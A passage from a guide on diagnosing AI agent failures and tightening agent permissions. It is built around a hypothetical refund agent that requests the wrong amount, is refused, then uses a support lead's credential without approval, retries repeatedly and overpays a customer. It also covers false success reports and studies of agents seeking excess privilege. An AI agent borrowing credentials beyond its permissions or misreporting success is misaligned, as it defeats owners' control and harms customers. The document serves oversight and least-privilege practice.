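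score of step *i* = *S*ᵢ + γ*B*ᵢ

*B*ᵢ is the average error score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly the model's attention connects them to step *i*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the timeouts give step 5 of R-204 an error score of 0.8, and the choice of €84 gives step 2 a score of 0.6. If the steps that depend on step 2 average 0.7, and the closing report, which depends on step 5, scores 0.3, then with γ = 1 step 2 totals 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and step 5 totals 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so step 2 now ranks higher. The method still needs a small set of labelled runs to choose settings such as γ.

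*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns from successful runs what normal work looks like. It scores how far each step of a failed run departs from that pattern, then passes the highest-scoring 20% of steps, and the steps directly connected to them, to a judge. This improved all six judging methods the researchers tried, raising accuracy at identifying the exact step that decided the failure by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

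### Results in late 2026

These are the best overall results that three recent papers report on all 184 runs of Who&When, beside the averages from 2025.

| Method | Judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025 (best method for each column) | GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, DuoTrace with an existing method | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.3% | 50.0% |
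| Deng and colleagues, DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |

DeFA's figures mean that it named the right agent in 133 runs and the right step in 97. With so few runs, the 95% interval around its step accuracy is about seven percentage points either way, which is wide enough to include the other two recent results. The set-ups also differ. Luo and colleagues gave the judge the right answer to each task and reran ten rival methods under the same conditions, but did not include DeFA or DuoTrace.

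A strong general model may do nearly as well without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted current models directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, and GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of short runs and 35.7% of long ones. These percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short and 28 long runs, about half the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with the table. Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of smaller models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best way of prompting that model. So a model's wrong answer doesn't prove that it lacked the information to find the step.

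The step column is the most useful one for an owner. Naming the agent at fault is easier because a team has few members, and it doesn't help the owner of a single agent. The step column also doesn't show that accuracy depends heavily on the length of the run. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA's accuracy fell to 17.2%.

People would most like help with reviewing long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with human labels. The decisive step came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. The paper's proposed method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs, and CoLFA later found it in 23.6%.

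High scores on artificial failures call for more caution. Who&When Pro creates its failures by replaying the start of a run and inserting one error, so the researchers know which step they changed. On 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time. These runs may be shorter than natural ones, and an inserted error may be easier to spot, so a supplier who quotes only this kind of score has not shown how well a tool works on failures of the owner's agent.

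### Running the step again

A judge reading a log can only estimate what a different action would have led to. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They want researchers to restore the run at the chosen point, change one thing and let the agent continue. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified a single paper that restored a working state and continued with the same agent, and the other identified three.

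The owner of the refund agent could test step 2 as follows.

1. Restore the situation just before step 2, with the same model version, settings and input, the same order and the same limits on both tokens.
2. Connect the refund tool to a stand-in for the payment service, with dummy tokens.
3. Let the agent continue ten times with nothing changed.
4. Let it continue ten more times after forcing its first refund request to be €48 with its own token.
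5. Count the runs in each group that end with one €48 refund and no use of the support lead's token.

Suppose one of the ten unchanged runs and nine of the ten corrected runs succeed. The 95% intervals for the success rates are roughly 0% to 45% and 55% to 100%, so the correction almost certainly helped, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If half the unchanged runs had succeeded, the original failure would have been partly due to chance.

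This shows whether the amount mattered, but not why the model chose it. To find out, the owner can start at the same point and change what the model reads instead of what it does, for example by removing the €84 total from the order tool's result. Another set of runs should replace irrelevant text of the same length instead, in case any change to the input alters the model's choice.

Small differences in a model's input can have large effects. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, researchers presented the same wrong claim, word for word, either as the model's own reasoning or as text from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

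#### Runs that don't repeat

A restored run may differ from the original before anyone edits it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They continued the run from each state with a fixed program instead of a language model, so that only the environment could vary. The restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools had a 5% chance of failing, and in 20 when the chance was 20%.

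The copies always matched one another, so comparing only the copies would have suggested that the replay was exact. But the saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position, all 24 states matched the original. The final scores had been the same throughout, so comparing them would also have missed the problem. Nobody has yet measured how much such differences change the behaviour of an agent with a real model.

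Exact replay is harder when a model is involved. Du and Chen require fixed model weights and a controlled environment. They also require one replay at a time, because running several together can change how the computer rounds numbers. An owner who uses a hosted model usually can't control these conditions. In that case, Du and Chen repeat the replay several times and report how closely the actions match those in the log. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the owner can only test a substitute.

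#### Replays that repeat the harm

Each replay of R-204 against the live payment service could send the customer more money. An idempotency key wouldn't solve this, because the service might return the old result for a reused key and would treat a new key as a new payment. Before replaying a run of any agent that can pay, delete or send, the owner should replace the real services with stand-ins and the real credentials with dummies.

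Playing back recorded answers works only until the agent makes a new request. The log of R-204 has no answer to a €48 refund request, so the stand-in has to apply the payment service's rules. It also needs a setting for the timeouts that began at step 4. The owner should run the test with and without them, because a corrected agent might still fail if the service went down a few seconds earlier.

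The state of the outside world also has to match the starting point. If the owner restored the model's input from step 2 but left the order marked as refunded, the agent would face a situation that never existed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that the same mismatch arises when a researcher repairs the history but keeps the damage the error caused.

### When no single step explains the failure

A run can contain two mistakes that are each enough to make it fail. Suppose the refund agent had chosen €84 and, in a later step, the wrong customer's card. If the same agent continued after each correction, correcting only the amount would send €48 to the wrong person, and correcting only the card would send €84 to the right one. Neither correction alone makes the run succeed, so the test finds no decisive step. Du and Chen's grade handles this case better. Both actions have to change, so |*X*| is 2 and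 each action receives a half.

R-204 has a related problem. Of the six identical requests in steps 4 and 5, the payment service processed only attempt 4.2. That attempt caused the payment, but removing it might not have prevented the overpayment, because another attempt might have gone through instead. Du and Chen first discard any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which would leave only 4.2 of the six to examine.

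The deciding step also depends on which failure the reviewer wants to explain. If the amount at step 2 had been correct, the agent would not have been refused and would probably never have used the support lead's token. A reviewer applying the earliest-error rule would therefore blame a breach of authority on a wrong amount. For overreach, the reviewer should instead look for the first step that exceeded the agent's permissions. In this run that was step 4, which the log shows without any replay.

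Some mistakes leave no sign in the log. The experts who labelled Who&When sometimes had to visit websites to learn whether information was missing there or an agent had failed to find it. Giving the judge the right answer to the task often helped. On the short runs, a judge that read step by step found the decisive step in 25.5% of cases with the answer and 15.3% without it. The paper's claim that the answer helped in every case is too strong, since its results include two small declines. For most live tasks, the owner has no answer key, so the nearest substitute is the outcome in the service's record.

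### Using the answer as a shortlist

Automated attribution is most useful when a person treats its answer as a place to start reading. On Who&When, a DeepSeek model that simply read the whole log found the exact step in only 14.7% of runs but came within three steps in 72.8%. DeFA, using the same model, came within three steps in 69.0%, so the simpler method was as good for narrowing down which steps to check. Both methods look better than they are by this measure, however, because the seven steps within that range make up most of a ten-step run. On LongRCA Bench, CoLFA came within five steps in 36.2% of runs, so a person who read only those nearby steps would miss the decisive one in nearly two-thirds of runs.

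A longer list of candidate steps can also miss the one that decided the failure. The steps that DeFA compared in its last stage included that step in 83.2% of runs. The reviewer should therefore add every refusal, credential change and action with lasting effects to the tool's list, and read back through the log from each one to the information the agent used.

The tools may also help an owner who wants to know where failures cluster. In the long runs of Who&When, all the judging methods identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, though they were often wrong about individual runs. When Deng and colleagues used feedback from DeFA to improve the written instructions for spreadsheet agents, accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original way of analysing failures. This gain is better evidence of practical value than a high attribution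 score, but it covers only one kind of work. Luo and colleagues say they haven't tested whether correcting the steps CoLFA names would repair the runs.

Such totals mislead if the judge tends to blame the same agent regardless of the evidence. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, blamed the first agent in a chain in 95% of cases where a document was missing, regardless of where the omission occurred. The judges could leave the origin blank, but did so in only 0.2% to 0.3% of the cases they reported. An owner can check for this bias by planting errors at known points in test runs and comparing the judge's answers with the true positions. The test set should also include runs in which no agent made a mistake, to see whether the judge still blames one.

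*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to keep people involved in attribution, and the accuracy on long runs supports that advice. For R-204, a useful shortlist would include steps 2, 4 and 5, and a person could choose among them in minutes by comparing the lamp's price with the amount requested. The finding should state how strong the evidence is. If the owner has only read the log, they can call step 2 the probable decisive step. After replaying the run, they can report how many replays succeeded with and without the correction.

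## Changing permissions after a review

Before changing any permission, the owner has to decide which kind of problem the review found. In run R-204, the service was right to refuse the request for €84, so raising the agent's limit from €50 to €100 would be a mistake, even though it is the quickest way to prevent another refusal like this one.

### From finding to change

| Finding | Change | In R-204 |
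|---|---|---|
| A rule refused an action that the task needed | Grant that action alone, on the objects concerned, with an expiry date | None, since the correct €48 refund was within the limit |
| A rule rightly refused a request | Keep the rule | Steps 2 and 3, €84 on token A |
| The rules allowed an action that did harm | Narrow the permission or require approval | The refund tool accepted more than the lamp's price |
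| The agent could reach a credential it should not have had | Remove the credential from its reach and replace it | Token L |
| Retries caused damage | Cap them across all layers of software | Six requests timed out, and one of them paid |
| The instruction or the model was at fault | Leave permissions alone and repair the cause | The model chose the order total |

The reviewer can judge whether a refusal was right by asking whether a correct run would have needed to make the same request. In R-204, it would not have. But if the lamp had cost €65, a correct run would have needed a refund above the limit, and the shop would have had a reason to allow one.

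*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places where an owner can narrow a permission: the tools that the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the arguments, the amount of data that the tool returns, and the authority that passes to a second agent. In R-204 the problem was in the arguments, so limiting the refund amount would leave the agent more useful than removing the refund tool.

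A new permission needs an expiry date because the need for it often ends before anyone thinks to remove it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes coding agents that keep permissions after finishing the part of a task that justified them. Its system, PORTICO, withdraws each permission when that part ends and rejects later attempts to use it. Some services already offer something similar. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), GitHub can issue an app a token that works for one hour and only on named projects.

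Deleting a credential from the agent's settings doesn't disable copies of it. Token L may remain in an old model input or a backup, so the shop should cancel it and issue the support lead a new one.

A cap on retries also has to limit how many times an agent can use each approval. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an agent can repeat an approved action when it retries, delegates or resumes after a crash, even if each attempt uses a new single-use token. To prevent this, the system that issues the tokens has to keep a persistent count of each approval's uses.

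The last row of the table applies most clearly when no sensible rule could have prevented the failure. If an agent misreads an order and writes a wrong summary, taking away its access to orders would stop it from writing any summary at all. The wrong amount in R-204 falls under two rows, because a clearer instruction may make the mistake rarer and a limit in the refund tool can block the payment when the model still gets the amount wrong.

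### Why the shop should keep the €50 limit

If the limit had been €100, the refund in step 2 would probably have gone through within seconds. The customer would have received €36 too much, and the agent would have reported success. The log would have contained no refusal, timeout or borrowed token, so nobody would have had much reason to check it. In the actual run, the overpayment went through because of the second token, not because the limit was too low.

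Other runs might still justify a higher limit. Suppose the shop finds 40 refused refunds in the past quarter. In 31 of them the agent asked for more than the item's price, and in the other 9 the item cost more than €50. The 9 are evidence that the shop needs a way to refund expensive items, perhaps with the support lead's approval. But a higher limit would also have paid many of the 31, which appear to repeat the mistake in R-204.

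The shop should make these changes instead:

1. Cancel token L and make sure the agent can't reach its replacement.
2. Have the refund tool accept an item from the order, not an amount, and look up the price itself. The model could still choose the wrong item, but it could no longer confuse the lamp's price with the total.
3. Give the refund tool one idempotency key per intended refund, a cap of three requests, a way to look up refunds and a plain warning after a timeout.

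There is evidence that telling the agent never to use another person's token wouldn't be enough, though it would be easier than changing permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Many did, and they did so more often after a tool had temporarily failed. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little in those cases. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of 11 agents chose excessive privilege in more than 30% of the benchmark's 544 scenarios. Further training reduced this substantially, but an owner who buys access to a model usually can't retrain it.

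### Why reviewing only refusals widens access

A refusal can give a reviewer reason to keep a rule or loosen it, but not to tighten it. If an owner reviews only refusals, permissions can therefore only stay the same or grow. Even a careful owner who grants two a month will add 24 in a year. Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can build up in this way.

Administrators had this problem long before AI agents. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) notes that users report refused requests but rarely notice or complain about excessive permissions, which may go undetected until after an attack. It cites a study of real fixes for refused access in which 38.1% of cases introduced a security fault. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) likewise describes administrators who grant too much access to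 allow one refused request.

In one example from *Multiview*, a volunteer needs to read applications from 2021, but the web server denies her access. An administrator could add her to the staff group, open the whole applications folder to her, or create a rule for the 2021 folder. All three would let her read them, but only the last gives her no more access than she needs, and it takes the most work. On a forum, the most popular answer to a similar problem was to turn off the server's access control altogether.

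Software can help an administrator compare fixes. Multiview tries different configuration changes, keeps those that grant the least access, and reports what else each would allow. In a test with 20 people and five real cases, it reduced insecure fixes from 44.0% to 2.0% and diagnosis time by 62.0%. The administrator still has to choose, because two fixes can each be minimal in a different way. One might let the refund agent pay more from a single account, while the other might let it pay the same amount from two. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) raises this problem for agents and notes that the benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* left out cases where reviewers couldn't tell which tool was more powerful.

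Users can widen permissions even without a review, to stop being asked for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allowed every command. Many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command.

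Repeated approvals are also weak grounds for a permanent rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, argues that such approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of preference. An owner who sets an action to "always allow" because it was approved 50 times may be relying on approvals that people gave without really deciding.

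### Comparing permissions granted with permissions used

The owner can find permissions that are too broad by listing everything the agent is allowed to do and marking what it did. The difference is often large. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but agents often work through the same kinds of account.

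Suppose the shop also has a bookkeeping agent with 20 permissions. Over the past 90 days it used 7 of them.

| Permissions | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Used in normal work | 6 | Keep |
| Used only in a run that overreached | 1 | Remove |
| Unused, and nobody can name a task that needs them | 10 | Remove |
| Unused, but needed in emergencies, such as restoring a deleted ledger | 2 | Grant for an hour, with approval |
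| Unused, but needed for the tax return every January | 1 | Grant on January 1, with expiry on February 1 |

The agent's everyday permissions fall from 20 to 6. A simpler rule, "keep what it used and remove the rest", would have kept the permission behind the overreach. It would also have removed access needed for the tax return, which would have failed in January.

If a yearly task could fall on any date, a 90-day log has about a 25% chance of containing it, so roughly three in four permissions used only for yearly tasks will look unused. The log for an October review won't include the January tax return. The owner can solve this without keeping full logs for longer, by recording the date on which the agent last used each permission and keeping that record for at least 13 months.

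The owner should compare limits as well as permissions. For example, an agent may be allowed to refund up to €500 and issue refunds every day, but never have correctly refunded more than €48. A list of unused permissions won't include the agent's refund permission, and so will miss the unused €452 between the agent's largest correct refund and its limit.

An agent's use of a permission doesn't prove that the task needed it, either. An agent may read a customer's whole history because it has access, even if the last order would be enough. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents need the permissions they request on the basis of a project's written rules. The software removes one permission at a time and reruns the task in a restricted environment. If the results pass the tests both with and without the permission, the task didn't need it. An owner could do the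 same with stand-in services and repeated runs. The result applies only to the tasks tested, so this method would also miss the tax return unless somebody included it.

### Deriving rules from access logs

Cloud providers offer tools that automate part of this comparison. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer, which can list unused access and draft new rules from logs. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, an administrator picks an account or role and a period of up to 90 days. The tool then reads the activity records in AWS's CloudTrail service and drafts a policy (a set of access rules) containing the actions it found.

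The administrator then has to finish the draft. The tool lists individual actions for some services but only the service itself for others. Where a rule could apply to a particular file store or database, the draft has a placeholder for the name. Attaching the finished policy doesn't narrow permissions while an older, broader policy is still in place, so the administrator has to remove the older one too.

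Several of the tool's limits matter for agents:

- It doesn't identify individual actions on data, such as those in Amazon's file storage. An agent that reads and writes files all day may therefore get a draft without the actions it uses most.
- It can't include a permission called PassRole, which lets an account hand a role to an AWS service, because CloudTrail doesn't record its use.
- It reads refused requests along with successful ones. The draft may thus contain actions that the current rules rightly forbid.
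- It works by account or role. If five agents share a role, the draft will cover everything that any of them did.

AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* lists 90 days as both the default and the maximum period, with limits of 100,000 log files and 25 gigabytes of data. The draft will often miss yearly tasks, and a busy account may have to use a shorter period to stay within the other two limits.

A log records what an agent did, including its mistakes, so a rule derived from the log can allow those mistakes. If the shop derived a rule for token L from the day of R-204, the rule would allow an agent to refund €84 for a €48 lamp. The owner should first remove runs with confirmed failures from the log. Because false successes look like normal work, the owner should also check a sample of the remaining runs against the services' records. AWS tells customers to use CloudTrail, not policy generation,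 for auditing.

### Research on least privilege for agents

"Least privilege" means giving a program or person only the access a job requires. The principle dates from the 1970s, but companies usually apply it by role, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, which software can read before the work starts. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 is about whether software can choose the permissions for each task, and how many legitimate tasks fail as a result.

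Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested permission limits on 600 task descriptions from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, which Noyan weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Limits by department removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions that an agent would hold if it had all 15. When a small language model also predicted which permissions each task needed, the share removed rose to 84.4%.

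The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks, and the 84.4% figure includes those wrong removals as gains. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, withheld necessary permissions in 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90 (roughly, nine in ten granted permissions should be necessary). No setting of either model met both conditions.

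A narrow rule sometimes works better than a general one. When Noyan replaced the model's judgement on external email with a fixed list of permitted cases, the share of tasks that lost a needed permission fell from 21% to 18%. Broad bans on combinations of permissions did worse. Without the model, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

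*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a rule that lets an agent use only the tools named in a plan. The plan covered 91.5% of the tool calls in ordinary runs, but it fully covered only 84.9% of runs, and a run fails if it lacks even one tool. The rule blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks, and 10.2% of attacks still succeeded. A more thorough check lowered the attack success rate by 7.0 percentage points but raised the share of harmless tasks that were flagged by 24.1 points.

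Many of those false alarms came from harmless lookups, and exempting local reads cut the share of blocked tasks by 7.9 points. *Progent* (2025), a system that sets rules for tools and their arguments, also allows read-only tools by default if they aren't sensitive. Allowing reads by default seems reasonable for a list of product prices, but for bank records or private messages it would let an agent overreach without changing anything. The owner therefore has to decide which reads are sensitive before exempting any.

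In some settings, a strict rule blocks legitimate work with no measurable benefit. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of permitted payees on simulated banking tasks. Both models resisted every attack without the list, so it could add little protection, although it did block seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. These percentages are rough, since each condition had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks. But first-time payments are common in real life, and a list built from past payments will block all of them.

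Software that drafts permission rules can make them too narrow and too broad at the same time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that fixed permission rules can leave out access that a task needs while granting unrelated sensitive access. An owner who counts permissions would see a shorter list and might not notice that it contains the wrong permissions.

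Parkinson and colleagues suggest making permissions temporary instead of trying to predict exactly which ones an agent will need. Their agent starts with few permissions and borrows more from a limited budget. Powerful permissions and repeated requests use up more of the budget. In their worked example, an agent repairing some software has the right to change it for 6 minutes, instead of the 20 it would have had if the right had been granted at the start of the task. If an attacker's instructions make the agent request access to 22 private projects, the owner receives one alarming summary instead of 22 prompts. Steady demand for a permission can trigger a request to make it permanent, but only the owner can approve that. Nobody has yet tested whether the budget would change what agents request.

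These results support using a model to suggest permission rules, which the owner can then try out on past runs before enforcing them. Enforcing the model's choices immediately could cause between a tenth and a fifth of legitimate tasks to fail.

### Testing a new rule on stored runs

Because the log contains every request with its arguments and credential, the owner can work out which past requests a new rule would have refused. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* does this for some of Google's cloud services. It evaluates each access attempt from the past 90 days under both the current and the proposed rules, and reports the attempts whose results differ. Evaluating the attempts under the current rules keeps the owner from attributing the effects of any rule changes made during those 90 days to the proposal.

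The simulator covers only a few types of service and can't evaluate rules with conditions, such as a grant that depends on a date. It reports those results as unknown, and the owner should treat them as untested. It also fails if there are more than 5,000 access records. At nine requests per run, as in R-204, an agent would reach that limit after about 555 runs, or about six a day. Uber built its own simulator, which uses 30 days of records for detailed access and 90 days for broader access.

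A rule about amounts, such as "refund no more than the item's price", needs the owner's own log and a short program.

1. Draw successful runs at random from the longest period available, and confirm in the service's record that they succeeded.
2. Apply the new rule to every request, and count the runs with at least one refusal. Counting requests would understate the effect, because one refusal can stop a whole run.
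3. Read every run that the rule would have blocked.
4. Apply the rule to the failed runs as well. If it would have allowed the run that prompted it, it isn't a remedy.
5. Let the rule run for a few weeks in a mode that records what it would refuse without refusing it.

Suppose the shop tests the price rule on 300 refunds recorded as successful, and the rule would have blocked 4 of them. In 3 of these, the agent had correctly refunded the delivery charge as well. The fourth was an overpayment that nobody had noticed, so blocking it would have been correct, and the run was a false success. The shop changes the rule to allow the item's price plus delivery. It then needs 300 different runs for the next test, because it has fitted the rule to the first 300.

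The second test blocks none of the 300 successful runs. If the rule would block 1% of such runs, the chance of seeing none blocked in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The shop can therefore be about 95% confident that the rule would block fewer than 1% of successful runs. For any sample with no cases, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

Even with no blocks in 300 runs, the rule could block just under 1% of refunds. At 10,000 refunds a month, that would leave almost 100 customers without a refund. The shop would need about 3,000 runs without a block to lower the bound to 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that future runs will resemble the sample. A reviewer can't tell from an October sample how the rule would affect returns after Christmas, and a yearly task could fail every time without noticeably changing the overall rate.

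Stored runs also cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It might have corrected the amount, given up or looked for another token. The method is therefore better for tightening rules than for loosening them. If the owner proposes to allow a request that the old rule refused, only a replay with stand-in services can show what would have followed.

### Tighter rules, human approval and reversible actions

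When an allowed action has done harm, the owner can forbid it in future, require a person to approve it, or make it possible to undo. How safe approval is depends largely on whether the person actually checks each action, though it looks like the safest compromise because a person decides each case.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check refused 89% of the same commands.

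Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. That is less likely to explain the decline during a session, because the testers worked under the same conditions throughout. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People seem more willing to object when they see a whole proposal than one command after another.

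*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found more resistance to overreach among 113 people without a software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. A second group reviewed only the actions a model selected, which included all seven overreaching ones, and approved 46% of those seven.

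A third group wrote standing rules in advance, and blocked overreaching actions the least. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133. The researcher added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is weaker than a fully randomised one. Even so, an owner shouldn't count "ask" as a tighter rule, because it postpones the decision until the agent is already offering to act.

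Poor approval prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that had damaged files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched approval prompts off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

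If the shop asks the support lead to approve a refund, the prompt should show the lamp's price beside the refund amount: "Refund €84 for a lamp that cost €48?" It should also list earlier refunds on the same order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to what came before it and shows the combined effect. On such a screen, the support lead could notice that refunds of €50 and €34 add up to the €84 the service had refused.

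Owners can measure whether reviewers actually check requests before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. It also recommends planting incorrect requests and blocking the actions from running even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers approve most of the planted requests, the agent is acting more independently than the company claims in its policy.

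A tighter rule works as well on the thousandth request as on the first. But it suits only limits that software can check, such as the price rule, since the refund tool can look up the price. It will also block some legitimate work, as the research on per-task permissions showed.

Making actions reversible protects against mistakes that no rule anticipated. A shop could hold each refund for an hour before paying it, and a file tool could move files to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them. This helps only if a person or program finds the mistake in time. The shop would need to compare each held refund with the order automatically, since a customer who is about to receive too much may not complain. Some actions can't be reversed, such as reading a private message or sending an email that a customer has since opened. There is also much less evidence on how well delays work for agents than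 on how well approvals do.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software always refuses the worst actions, always allows the low-risk ones, and leaves the rest to a person. For example, the refund agent's tool could refuse to pay more than the item's price plus delivery, pay correct refunds up to €50 after an hour's hold, and send larger ones to the support lead. If 5% of 200 daily refunds exceed €50, the support lead would see 10 requests a day instead of 200 and be more likely to read them.

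### What the change record must hold

A year later, somebody may see the refund tool's price rule refuse a request and want to remove the rule. To judge whether that is safe, they need to know why it exists. The owner should write a separate record for each changed rule, because a later reviewer may want to reverse one change and keep another. For R-204, two of the records might look like this.

| Field | Change 1 | Change 2 |
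|---|---|---|
| Run that prompted it | R-204, attempt 4.2 | R-204, step 2 |
| Finding | The agent used the support lead's token without approval | The agent requested €84 for a €48 lamp |
| Who decided | Manager of customer service, with the support lead | Manager of customer service |
| Old rule | The agent could reach token L, limit €500 | The refund tool accepted any amount within the token's limit |
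| New rule | The agent can reach token A only | The refund tool pays the item's price plus delivery, and no more |
| Test | None of 300 successful runs had used token L | Would have blocked none of 300 successful runs, and would have blocked R-204 |
| Date of change | October 12, 2026 | October 26, 2026 |
| Review date | January 11, 2027 | January 25, 2027 |

The record should include the old and new rules in full, or version numbers that lead to the full text, so that anyone can restore the old rule. It should name the person who decided on the change, and that person should have authority over the permission. If a model drafted the rule, the record should note that, but still list the person who accepted it as the one who decided.

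The shop should also record its decision to keep the €50 limit, with the reason and the 31 mistaken and 9 legitimate refusals. Otherwise the next reviewer who finds a refused refund may raise the limit without knowing that the shop had already considered it.

On the review date, the owner counts the requests each new rule has refused, reads those runs, and again compares the permissions granted with those used. A temporary grant should lapse on that date unless somebody renews it, and a restriction should stay unless somebody finds a reason to lift it. A missed review then leaves the agent with too little access rather than too much, which is better because users will report missing permissions but probably not excess ones.
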